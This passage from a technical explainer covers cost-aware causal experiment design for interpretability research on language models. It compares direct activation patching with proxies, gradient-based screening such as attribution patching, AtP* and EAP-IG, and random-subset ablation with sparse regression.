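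The same procedure also finds the optimum in the previous section's example with a, b, c and d, where it sets b and d at a total cost of 5. But it doesn't always find the cheapest way to identify an effect. Its graphical test is sufficient but not necessary for adjustment, so Elahi and colleagues claim the minimum only among plans that pass the test. Some effects can also be identified without any adjustment set. In the front-door graph, where M acts on Y only through a recorded W, the records are enough to identify M's effect on Y. The cut still includes setting M, because nothing else breaks the link through the hidden cause that M and Y share.

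Running the cut on the hedge hull instead of the whole graph avoids that mistake, because the front-door graph contains no hedge. Elahi and colleagues prove that the resulting intervention never costs more than the one found by the first heuristic of Akbari and colleagues, which breaks chains of two-headed edges.

### What the price leaves out

The price of 2 is for an experiment that identifies the effect, but it doesn't account for how many people the experiment needs. Elahi and colleagues list finite samples as a question for future work in their conference slides. The example shows how much the sample size can matter.

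Suppose the prices are per participant. If the experimenter gives everyone the same A, M has a variance of 1. A direct experiment could set M to −3 for half the participants and +3 for the other half, which would give M a variance of 9. The proxy experiment therefore needs nine times as many participants for the same precision. Each one costs a fifth as much, so the proxy experiment costs 1.8 times as much in total.

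The experimenter can do better by setting A to −3 for half the participants and +3 for the other half. This raises the variance of M to 10, so the proxy experiment needs slightly fewer participants than the direct experiment, and its total cost falls to 18% of the direct experiment's. The pooled regression is still valid because A affects Y only through M.

### Adding a skip connection

Now let A also affect Y directly, as an early component of a transformer does through the residual stream:

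Y = M + A + U2

If we delete M, A still reaches Y, so S is now {A, Y} instead of {Y}. A and Y share the hidden cause U2, so they form one district. The experiment for a district can't set the district's members, so we can't set A. M is a parent of the district because it has an arrow into Y, and it shares the hidden cause U1 with A. By the must-intervene rule, every sufficient experiment therefore sets M, and the cost returns to 10. The minimum cut gives the same answer because "set M" is now linked directly to "record A", one of the nodes the cut has to disconnect from M.

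Two small systems show why setting A no longer helps, even though the experimenter could still hold it fixed and watch M vary. In both, U1 and U2 are fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, and ⊕ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1.

First system: A = U1 ⊕ U2, M = U1, Y = A ⊕ M ⊕ U2

Second system: A = U2, M = U1, Y = A ⊕ U2

Both are compatible with the graph, because an arrow in a causal graph only means that an influence is possible.

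| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Records | A and M are unrelated coin flips, Y is always 0 | the same |
| After do(A) | M and Y are unrelated coin flips | the same |
| After do(M) | Y is 1 half the time | Y is always 0 |

In the first system, overwriting M spoils the output half the time. In the second, M has no effect at all. Neither the records nor any number of experiments on A can distinguish them. The difficulty is that do(M) leaves A at its natural value, which carries information about U2, while do(A) destroys that information. (Y is constant in the records, but this isn't what causes the problem. Flipping Y at random on 1% of occasions would give every combination a positive probability and leave the systems just as hard to tell apart.)

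The proxy can still work under assumptions about the functions. If the researcher knows the system is linear, holding A fixed and regressing Y on M gives 1 with or without the skip connection, still at a cost of 2. A researcher who varies A to gain precision must now adjust for it, because a pooled regression with A at −3 and +3 would give 1.9 instead of 1.

Linearity is a strong assumption. In random linear systems with ten variables, Ding and Zhang found that records alone determined 95.5% of the weights, and two interventions raised this to 98.6%. A transformer's important heads don't behave linearly. Noising and denoising would give the same effect in a linear system, but they give very different effects for the name mover head L9H9.

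### Why this happens throughout a residual network

The argument in this subsection is a new derivation from the rules for hedges and districts, and no published source seems to make it.

Suppose that every other recorded variable has some route to the output that avoids M. Deleting M then disconnects none of them from the output, so S contains every recorded variable except M. In this case, the minimum cost of identifying M's effect is either zero or the cost of intervening on M itself, so intervening on a proxy instead never lowers the cost.

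To see why, suppose the records don't identify the effect, so some district of S has a hedge. The hedge must contain M, because the other variables are already in separate districts. Every variable in a hedge has a directed path that stays inside the hedge, so M has an arrow to some variable w in it. Let D be the district of S that contains w. No two-headed edge connects D to another district of S, so only a two-headed edge to M can connect D to the rest of the hedge. M is therefore a parent of D that also shares a hidden cause with D, so the must-intervene rule applies to it. Setting M alone is also enough, because every hedge contains M.

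Transformers meet the condition for nearly every choice of M. Each earlier head or MLP adds its output to the residual stream, which carries it past M, and each later one affects the model's output without going back through M. Under the theory, the recommended approach then depends on how much of M's input the researcher has recorded.

If the records omit an earlier component, that component is a hidden common cause of M and Y, and M also writes to the stream that Y depends on. The experiment must therefore set M.

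If the records contain all of M's inputs, then in theory no intervention is needed. But positivity fails in this case, so the researcher almost always has to overwrite M here too.

A few variables can affect the model's output only through one component. An attention head uses its query vector only to compute its attention pattern, the weights it gives to each token, and the pattern affects the rest of the network only through the head's output. Skip connections also stay within one token position, so in GPT-2 small, the second-to-last MLP layer's output at an earlier token can affect the final token's logits only through the last layer's attention. If M is that layer's entire attention output, the MLP output has no path to those logits that bypasses M. Proxies are possible in such places, but intervening on them would still have to take fewer resources than overwriting M.

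### One price for the whole pass

The theory adds up the costs of the variables that an experiment sets, so setting A costs 2, setting M costs 10 and setting both costs 12. On a network, each of these experiments takes one patched pass per prompt, and overwriting a stored vector adds very little computation to the billions of multiplications in the rest of the pass.

Akbari and colleagues allow for non-additive costs by letting the researcher assign a separate cost to each set of variables. The NP-completeness proof then no longer applies, but only because the list of costs is exponentially long.

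The problem is much simpler in the special case where every experiment costs one unit, however many variables it sets. This case satisfies their condition that further experiments never lower the total cost, so one experiment still suffices for a single district. Finding a minimum-cost experiment then takes no algorithm. If the records don't identify M's effect, the researcher must run at least one experiment, and setting M directly always works. No alternative can cost less, even in a network without skip connections.

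Proxies compare even less favorably when computation is counted more exactly. A program can restart from stored values at the patched layer, so patching a later layer takes less computation. In GPT-2 small, whose twelve layers are numbered from 0 to 11, patching a head in layer 9 means recomputing three layers. A proxy for that head would have to be upstream. If it were in layer 3, the program would have to recompute nine layers, about three times as much work for an indirect measurement of the same effect.

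If overwriting fifty components takes no more compute than overwriting one, a researcher can try to learn about many of them from the same pass. The researcher then has to choose combinations that allow the separate effects to be recovered. This is a different design problem from finding the set of components that identifies one effect with the least compute.

### Where a proxy could still pay

A proxy can save effort only if the target is much harder to set than something upstream, and the upstream variable has no route around the target. The second condition is not enough by itself, because it can hold where no experiment is needed. In Asiaee's running example, a small feedforward network, the input determines a layer H1, H1 determines H2, and H2 determines the output Y. H2 as a whole has no bypass, but since Y depends on nothing else, a record of H2 and Y on some input already shows what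 would happen if H2 were set to that value. (A single neuron in H2 does have a bypass, through the other neurons in its layer.) The residual stream at a given depth, taken at all positions together, is the same kind of bottleneck, so replacing all of it with its values from another prompt of the same length reproduces that prompt's output.

Some components can't be overwritten at all, so the researcher has to intervene on others. Elahi and colleagues give a medical example, in which doctors can't experiment with drugs that patients need for immediate, life-threatening conditions but can adjust their diabetes medication. Similarly, fast implementations of attention often compute a head's output without ever storing its attention pattern, so a program has no pattern to replace. It can replace the query vector instead, and any change in the output must have come through the pattern. This method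 can test only patterns that some query produces. Researchers can usually also rewrite the attention code.

Systems of several models are more promising, because they can have real hidden causes and some interventions on them can be much harder to make than others. Suppose an assistant writes a search query A, another company's search service returns a document M, and a second model writes the answer Y from the document and some private user data. The researcher wants to know how the document affects the answer, but can only replace the query, not alter the document on its way to the second model. The user data also influences the query, so it is a hidden common cause of A and Y. An unrecorded regional setting might also influence both the query and the choice of document.

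This is the graph of the worked example. The researcher can fix the query, let the service return different documents as its ranking and regional settings vary, and compare the answers. Unlike the activations of a single network, M can vary here after A is fixed. But the plan requires that the second model receive only the document. If it also receives the query, as it would in many designs, A can affect Y without going through M, and the experiment on A no longer identifies the effect. The experiment also fails if the private data influences which document the service returns, because the private data is then a direct hidden cause of both M and Y.

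Recording may also cost money in a system like this. *Cost-Aware Optimized Front-Door Experimental Design* (2026) assigns each unit a base cost plus a charge for each further measurement. It chooses how often to take those measurements so that the estimate is as precise as the budget allows. In its experiments, the budget was two thirds of what measuring everything would cost. Akbari and colleagues treat all recording as free, which is nearly true for activations in a network the researcher runs but less so for logs held by another company.

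If no experiment within the budget identifies the effect, the researcher may still be able to narrow the range of possible values. In *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, Maringgele and Etesami (2026) choose the experiments that guarantee the greatest narrowing within a budget. Their cost function assigns a cost to each combination of experiments, so it can account for shared passes or equipment. It can also assign a cost to an assumption, such as that a treatment never harms anyone.

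In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know the probability that a treatment is both necessary and sufficient for an outcome. Records alone place it between 0 and 0.6. An experiment that gives everyone the treatment guarantees a range no wider than 0.5, and so does one that withholds it from everyone. Running both guarantees a range no wider than 0.4. If each experiment costs 1 and the budget is 1, the researcher can run either one but not both.

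The method needs variables with a known, finite list of values, so a researcher would first have to sort continuous activations into categories. The number of candidate experiments also grows exponentially, from 4⁷ (16,384) for seven on-off variables to 4¹⁴⁴, an 87-digit number, for 144 on-off heads. Maringgele and Etesami can discard 50 to 88% of candidates on average by inspecting the graph alone, but that would make little difference with 144 heads. The method seems better suited to a system with a few large parts.

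### Published applications to neural networks

Two arXiv searches found no paper that uses minimum-cost intervention design to choose experiments on neural network components. The searches were limited and relied mostly on excerpts, so they could have missed one, particularly if it uses different terms.

*CIDER-FM* (2026) combines neural networks with surrogate experiments, but it uses the network to predict effects in other systems. One test compares two systems. In the first, Z affects T and T affects Y, while in the second, Y affects T and T affects Z. Both produce the same observational data, yet setting T to 2 gives an average Y of 1.8 in the first and 0 in the second. An experiment on Z distinguishes them because Z affects T only in the first, and the predictor can use that result without seeing an experiment on T.

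*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a trained network as a causal model, with the activations as its variables and the computation graph as its causal graph. It asks whether a given set of queries can distinguish one explanation of the network from another. This is an identification question, but it concerns whole explanations, and the paper doesn't use its framework to look for a cheaper substitute for a particular intervention.

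## Screening components with gradients

Each intervention on a neural network takes about one pass, whichever component it sets, so a study has to run fewer passes to save compute. Nanda introduced attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every possible patch at once. The estimates are rough, but a researcher can use them to pick out the few components worth patching.

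### From a patch to a gradient

Let a be a component's activation in the clean run and a' its activation in the corrupted run. F is the metric as a function of that activation, with the rest of the network running on the clean prompt. Noising the component changes the metric by F(a') − F(a), and a Taylor expansion around a gives

F(a') − F(a) = ∇F(a) · (a' − a) + terms of second and higher order

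Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the others:

estimated effect = ∇F(a) · (a' − a)

The gradient ∇F(a) contains one slope for each number in the activation. If the activation is (2, 1) in the clean run and (0, 4) in the corrupted run, and the slopes are 0.5 and −0.1, the estimate is 0.5 × (−2) + (−0.1) × 3 = −1.3. For denoising, the two runs swap roles, so the gradient comes from the corrupted run.

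The two ordinary runs provide a and a' for every component, and one backward pass provides all the gradients. The backward pass, which is the same calculation used in training, starts at the metric and applies the chain rule back through the layers, so it computes the gradient for every later activation on its way to the earliest layer. Each gradient accounts for all the routes from that component to the output. Kramár and colleagues therefore count two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. A backward pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so the total is about four forward passes, whether the network has 144 components or 2.7 billion.

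Edge attribution patching (EAP) extends the method to edges. It estimates the effect of patching only what component v receives from component u by multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient at v's input. One backward pass provides the gradients for all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers of GPT-2 small.

### What a gradient score can establish

A gradient contains information that recorded activations lack. In the earlier example with M = 2A and Y = M + A, a million records couldn't separate M's effect from A's. A backward pass gives a slope of 1 for M because it uses the network's formulas. That slope is the exact per-unit effect of an infinitely small intervention on M.

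In a patching study, however, the researcher wants to know the effect of a full-sized patch. Estimating that effect from the slope assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate from a to a', and the calculation doesn't test this assumption. A gradient score is therefore a guess at what the patch would show, and the researcher still has to run the patch to identify the effect.

### Two kinds of false negative

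The error can be large. Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two tokens. The weight on the first token is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the difference between the tokens' attention scores. Attending fully to the first token adds 4 to the logit difference, and attending to the second adds nothing. In the clean run, s is 8, so the first token's weight is 0.9997. Patching the head's query vector changes s to −2, which lowers the weight to 0.119. The patch therefore changes the logit difference by 4 × (0.119 − 0.9997) = −3.52.

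The curve is almost flat at s = 8, with a slope of 0.000335. Attribution patching therefore estimates the effect as 4 × 0.000335 × (−10) = −0.013, which is too small in magnitude by a factor of about 260. A researcher who screened by this score would reject a component that almost determines the answer.

Kramár and colleagues call this problem saturation and found many such false negatives among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B, an open language model. Their correction, the QK fix, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. In the example it gives 4 × (0.119 − 0.9997), which is exact because the rest of the example is linear. Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

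The second kind of false negative comes from cancellation. Suppose a component adds 2.0 to the metric directly, but a later layer responds by subtracting 1.8, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the later layer's response by 10%, the estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true effect.

GradDrop corrects this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution. It adds up the absolute scores and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the network in the example has ten layers. Blocking the layer that responds gives a score of 2.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.02. The combined score is 2.16/9 = 0.24, enough to keep the component on the list. GradDrop needs as many extra backward passes as there are layers, or about half as many if the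 program reuses intermediate results.

There is less evidence for cancellation than for saturation. In one test, the three most significant neurons that GradDrop recovered had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two ratios suggest heavy cancellation between direct and indirect routes. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation that hid it must have been between indirect routes.

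### How AtP* compares with other fast methods

AtP* is attribution patching with both corrections. Kramár and colleagues compared it with plain attribution patching and several alternatives on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The alternatives included patching components one by one in an uninformed order and three methods that patch components in groups.

Their measure counts the forward passes needed to find the K components with the largest true effects. Each method first ranks the components, and the researcher then patches them one at a time from the top until all K have been found. The count includes the passes used to produce the ranking. With a perfect ranking, patching would take K passes. Each false positive adds only one pass, but a single false negative far down the list can add a great many.

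Attribution patching clearly outperformed every alternative, and AtP* did better still. AtP* needed much less compute to find 90% of the top components than to find all of them, so the false negatives that remained were a small minority. The methods did only slightly worse on two unrelated snippets of web text than on carefully matched prompts. GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. For such averages, Kramár and colleagues recommend the QK fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

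They tested only rankings, so their results don't show that the scores are close to the true effects. They also tested only small components, and they are less sure that gradients work for larger changes, such as replacing a whole layer's output or the residual stream.

### Averaging the gradient over several points

Integrated gradients, another remedy for saturation, averages the slope at several points between the clean and corrupted values instead of using the slope at one end. In the attention example, the slopes at s = 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1 average 0.0892, so the estimate becomes 4 × 0.0892 × (−10) = −3.57, within 2% of the true effect of −3.52.

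EAP-IG applies this idea to edges. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. The inputs version blends the encodings of the two prompts in Z steps and lets the network compute everything else, which takes about Z forward passes with their gradients. The activations version blends the activations one layer at a time, which takes Z passes per layer. With the usual Z = 5 and a 12-layer model, the inputs version takes about 5 passes and the activations version about 60.

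*Beyond Patching* (2026) likewise presents EAP-IG as a remedy for saturation. But the inputs version changes the whole prompt gradually, so it doesn't follow the path of any single patch. In the earlier toy case where the output needs both a component M and its bypass B, Y = M × B. The slope with respect to M is B, which rises from 0 to 1 along the way and averages 0.5. The score is therefore 0.5, while noising gives 1 and denoising gives 0. When either M or B suffices, the score is again 0.5, but noising gives 0 and denoising gives 1. More steps wouldn't bring the score closer to either effect. This may be an advantage for screening, because both kinds of component stay on the list.

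Relevance patching (*RelP*, 2025) is a newer variant that replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing credit for the output back from layer to layer. It still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used it instead of integrated gradients on Llama 3.1 models and concluded that it works well for neurons and for edges between larger modules. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses both relevance patching and EAP-IG, so neither method has replaced the other.

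### Where the remaining error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examine the largest term that attribution patching drops. With δ = a' − a and H the matrix of second derivatives of F at a, the error is

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The term δᵀHδ measures how much the slope changes along the patch. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched neuron's own activation function in three model families, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting for the neuron's curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

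The correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate, either once or in five smaller steps. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
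| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well on most of the IOI tests but hardly helps with factual recall, where the errors are largest. On Pythia-410M, the patch is so large that a single step overshoots.

A bigger objection is that the one-step correction takes more computation than patching. Each head needs its own correction, which takes one forward and two backward passes, while patching the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. Zhang and Wang suggest flagging a component when the correction exceeds 0.3 times its score. In their test on Pythia-410M, this rule caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. Applying the rule to every head also takes more computation than patching every head. Their finding about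 where the error comes from is useful, but a researcher who suspects a particular head can check it with less computation by patching it.

### Benchmarks against exact patching

Mueller and colleagues tested whether high-scoring edges make good circuits. They built circuits of ten sizes from each method's ranking, replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from a counterfactual prompt, and checked how much of the model's logit difference remained. Their circuit-model distance is 0 if the circuits of every size match the model. Exact edge patching was computationally feasible only for the two smallest models.

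| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Approximations surprisingly beat the exact effects on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was slow, and that patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together. The second explanation matters more for interpreting the benchmark, because it means that a good score doesn't show that a method estimates individual effects accurately. On a small model with a known circuit, exact patching even ranked edges in the circuit below edges outside it more often than not. Too few examples should push a ranking towards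 chance, not below it, so something else must have contributed.

EAP-IG with inputs did best on average, but the extra steps don't always help. On difficult science questions with Llama-3.1 8B, plain EAP did better, with a distance of 0.18, compared with 0.22 for the inputs version and 0.37 for the activations version. In a later competition on the same benchmark, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods or filtering out components with unstable contributions was particularly effective.

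### Scores that change from prompt to prompt

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measures how much edge effects in GPT-2 small vary across prompts. The standard deviation of the exact effects was often about half the mean, while that of edge attribution patching (EAP) scores often exceeded the mean. Doubling this ratio requires four times as many prompts for the same relative precision. When a model has many components, four times as many gradient passes still take far less compute than intervening on every component.

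The ranking can change with the sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues resampled their datasets 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each new sample. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56% of the edges that appeared in either. Changing the settings had even larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, some variants produced circuits that overlapped less than 10% with the median circuit.

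Some of this is weak evidence about the scores themselves. The IOI circuits in the Llama comparison had sizes of only 3 to 12 and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were poor circuits under every setting. With a fixed cut-off, a tiny change in score can also add or remove an edge. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80%. For a screen, the practical response is to treat components near the cut-off as undecided and patch them.

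### Screening, then confirming

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the gradient scores as a filter before patching. The researcher computes the scores on all prompt pairs, ranks the components by average absolute score, and patches them in order, starting with the highest. Averaging absolute values prevents positive and negative scores on different prompts from cancelling. The researcher reports only the effects measured by patching.

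The number of components to confirm depends on the task. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched the top-scoring neurons in layers of Gemma-2-9B, which have 14,336 neurons each, and kept the estimates for the rest. To reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect, they had to patch 32 neurons per layer for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for IOI and 5,664 for factual recall.

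A better way to choose the cut-off is to start from the smallest effect that would matter to the study, such as 0.1 in logit difference, and set the cut-off for the score well below it. In GPT-2 small, the previous-token head L4H11 has the 7th-largest true effect on IOI, but Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching understates this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. A researcher who confirmed only the top 26 heads, the size of the known circuit, would miss it. A cut-off of 0.02 would allow for a fivefold underestimate of a 0.1 effect. The researcher can then continue down the ranking until a long run of patches produces no effect above 0.1.

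However wide the margin, the screen will miss a saturated component whose score is 260 times too small. To estimate how many important components the screen has missed, the researcher has to patch a random sample of the rejected ones. Suppose a study screens 10,000 components, patches the top 200 and finds 40 with effects above 0.1. It then patches 300 of the remaining 9,800 at random and finds 3 more, or 1% of the sample. If the same share of all 9,800 is important, the screen missed 98 components and probably found only 40 of about 138, or 29%. Because the sample is so small, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 20 to 280.

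If the sample had contained no important components, the missed share would be below 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence by the usual rule of thumb, so up to 98 important components could remain. To show that fewer than 10 remain, the researcher would need a sample of nearly 3,000 with no important components in it. Even then, the study would take about 3,200 patched passes per prompt pair instead of 10,000. Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off can help, if the calculation weights each group correctly.

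The sample has to be random because errors at the top of the ranking don't represent those further down. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using measured errors to correct the scores of unpatched neurons. Shifting those scores by the median error of the top-scoring neurons made the result worse in eight of nine settings. Correcting them with a small sample from all parts of the ranking reduced the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch more top-scoring neurons. Samples of 32 or 64 neurons per layer gave most of the benefit. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction matters mainly to researchers who need accurate values for the many small ones.

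Sometimes the sample or the resulting circuit shows that the screen doesn't work. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, reports that edge attribution patching didn't produce reasonably faithful circuits. The researchers used activation patching instead and tested only attention heads to limit the computation.

Kramár and colleagues look for rare large effects among rejected components by patching random subsets of them together, which is faster than patching them one at a time. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. The difference estimates that component's own effect if effects are roughly additive. They then use a t-test to check whether the data rule out an effect of at least θ. The smallest θ that the tests can rule out for every rejected component is,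 at the chosen confidence level, an upper bound on the largest effect the screen has missed. The bound also assumes that the subset averages are close enough to normally distributed for the t-test.

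## Testing many components in the same forward pass

Overwriting fifty activations takes about as much compute as overwriting one, so a single patched pass can test fifty components together. But the pass gives only their combined effect, so the researcher needs further passes with other combinations to find out which components are responsible. The number of further passes depends on how many components matter and how they interact.

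### Patching blocks and splitting them

In a halving search, the researcher patches all the components at once. If the output changes, they split the set into two blocks and patch each block separately. They drop any block that has no effect and keep splitting the others until each contains a single component.

Suppose 4 of 1,024 components matter. The search takes one pass for the full set, two for the halves and four for the quarters. In the worst case, each quarter contains one of the four components. Each of the remaining eight rounds then splits four blocks, which takes eight passes. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 × 8 = 71 patched passes per prompt pair, compared with 1,024 for a sweep. For N components of which k matter, both powers of 2, the maximum is

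2k log₂(N/k) + 2k − 1

The saving disappears when many components matter. If only the 26 circuit heads among GPT-2 small's 144 heads matter, a halving search takes up to 199 passes, 55 more than testing each head separately.

The idea comes from disease screening, where a laboratory pools blood samples and retests people individually only if the pool is positive. *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning* (Liang and Zou, 2020) applied it to a network's inputs, running up to 16 images through an image-moderation network in one forward pass and cutting computation by over 73%. No published study seems to use repeated halving on the components of a transformer. The closest is perhaps *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026), which trained an agent to prune the edges of GPT-2 small. The agent can cut up to 30 edges at once and check the result with one forward pass. Its policy carries over to new tasks,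 but Khadka reports that it doesn't match a separate search for each task on circuit size or computation.

Halving can miss important components when opposite effects cancel within a block. On IOI, noising the S-inhibition head L8H6 lowers the logit difference by 1.21, while noising the negative name mover L10H7 raises it by 1.25. If these effects simply added up, patching both heads would change the output by only 0.04, and the search would drop them. In fact, noising L10H7 raises the logit difference only half as much once L8H6 is patched, so patching both would lower it by about 0.6. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) guards against cancellation by requiring that the output stay unchanged when all the supposedly unimportant components are removed together, and when any subset of them is removed.

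Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer and they fall into different halves, patching everything has an effect but patching either half alone has none. The search then stops after three passes without finding either component. The researcher can still tell that something is wrong, because the whole block had an effect and neither half did.

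Keeping similar components next to each other makes the search separate them as late as possible. The search may then end with a pair that matters jointly, which is a useful result. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) proposes such groups by using recorded activations to cluster heads that tend to be active together. It then ablates a whole cluster and compares the damage with that from ablating five matched groups of random heads.

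### Ablating random subsets

Another approach is to ablate a random selection of components in every pass and use regression to separate their effects. Let x_j be 1 in the passes that ablate component j and 0 in the others. The regression fits

output ≈ b + Σ_j w_j x_j

so w_j estimates how the output changes when component j is off. Each pass provides information about every component, since each is either on or off. The passes don't depend on one another's results, so they can all run in parallel, while halving 1,024 components takes 11 successive rounds.

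This regression avoids the problems that recorded activations cause. A random-number generator determines whether each component is ablated, so neither the prompt nor any upstream activation can influence the choice. The only arrow into x_j comes from the generator, so there is no back-door path to adjust for. Positivity also holds, because every combination of on and off has a positive probability.

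What the coefficients measure is less obvious. Consider again the network with M = 2A and Y = M + A, on a prompt where A is 1, and use zero ablation:

| A | M | Output |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 3 |
| on | off | 1 |
| off | on | 0 |
| off | off | 0 |

Ablating M lowers the output by 2 if A is on. If A is off, ablating M has no effect, because M is already zero. With each component off half the time, the regression gives M a coefficient of −1, the average of −2 and 0. With each off 10% of the time, the coefficient is −1.8. Both are correct averages over the random states of the other components. The effects of ablation therefore aren't additive, even in this network, where every formula is linear.

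If each component is off with probability p, a small p gives nearly the same effect as noising one component at a time. A p close to 1 measures what a component contributes when nearly all the others are off, which is more like denoising. At p = 0.5 the coefficient is, apart from its sign, the Banzhaf value, which is used in game theory to measure a player's influence.

Raising the ablation probability p also makes redundant components easier to detect, but it disrupts behaviours that need many components. If any one of c components suffices, ablating one matters only when the other c − 1 are also ablated, so its average effect is p^(c−1) of the full effect. For three interchangeable components, that is 1% at p = 0.1 and 25% at p = 0.5. If the output needs all c components, ablating one matters only when the others are intact, so the share is (1 − p)^(c−1). For a chain of 26 components, that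 is 7% at p = 0.1 and about one in 34 million at p = 0.5.

The opposite effects of two components no longer cancel out, because about half the passes (at p = 0.5) ablate one without the other. This requires a signed metric such as the logit difference. A distance such as the KL divergence counts any change as positive, so if ablating either component alone gives a distance of 1 and ablating both gives 0, both coefficients are zero at p = 0.5.

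Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) used this design on image classifiers in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. Their method, COAR, ablates a random 5 or 10% of the components by setting their weights to zero and fits an ordinary linear regression for each image. It predicted the results of new random ablations better than did scores from ablating one component at a time.

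However, COAR doesn't save passes. It used 50,000 ablations for a network with 2,306 components (about 22 per component) and 200,000 for one with 82,944 (about 2.4 per component). Ordinary regression needs at least as many passes as there are unknown weights. A researcher who wants to use fewer passes than a sweep has to assume that most of the weights are close to zero.

### Sparse regression

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, make that assumption and replace ordinary regression with the Lasso. Theory suggests that if k of N components matter and their effects add up, the number of measurements needed grows only in proportion to k log(N/k). The theory doesn't specify the constant, so they chose the number of measurements by experiment.

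One study zeroed random sets of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy on a task, then ablated the five heads with the most negative coefficients. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the number of evaluations each search used.

| Task | Greedy search (5,120) | One head at a time (1,024) | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | −55.4 | −47.9 | −48.4 (100) |
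| Programming | −20.0 | −17.0 | −16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | −87.5 | −59.9 | −85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | −59.3 | −43.4 | −34.5 (100) |

The random-subset results come from a balanced design in which every head is switched off about equally often. Flipping a separate coin for each head did worse on three of the four tasks and no better on the other. The maths result looks somewhat lucky. Over three random seeds, 100 evaluations gave an average drop of 40.6 points, and reaching 52.4 took 300 evaluations.

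For maths, each evaluation here requires the model to write answers to 100 problems, rather than run a single patched pass, so 100 evaluations require 10,000 written answers. That is still about a tenth as many as testing heads one at a time would require.

The method is better at finding a damaging set of heads than at ranking individual heads. With 300 evaluations, it found an average of 53% of the top five heads from the one-at-a-time search and 27% of the top ten. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for most of the drop in maths, so the rest of the ranking matters little. The reference ranking is also uncertain, because accuracy on 100 problems has a standard error of up to 5 points. A researcher studying individual effects can use the regression to make a shortlist, but then has to patch the heads on it.

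Some heads matter for nearly every task. Ablating L1H29 alone lowers maths accuracy by 81 points and programming accuracy by 63. Ablating a random subset that includes such a head reveals almost nothing about the other heads in the subset, because accuracy is already near zero. It therefore makes sense to identify these heads beforehand and leave them on.

Greedy search caused the most damage on every task, probably because it chooses each head with the earlier ones already ablated. It ablates the most damaging head, tests each remaining head with that one still ablated, adds the most damaging of these, and repeats. The search can therefore find a backup head after ablating the head it replaces. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses a similar search to check a set of heads it had found by scoring them individually. That search stops when the next head adds less than 5%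 of the first head's effect, or after ten heads.

### How the effects of several components combine

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an exact formula for how far a joint effect departs from the sum of its parts. Let Y(C) be the metric on the clean prompt when every component in the set C has its corrupted value, and Y(∅) the metric when none does. Then

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum covers the individual components in C. The second covers every subset T of two or more, and xINT(T) is the part of the joint effect that no smaller subset accounts for. For two components A and B,

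xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(∅) − Y(A, B)

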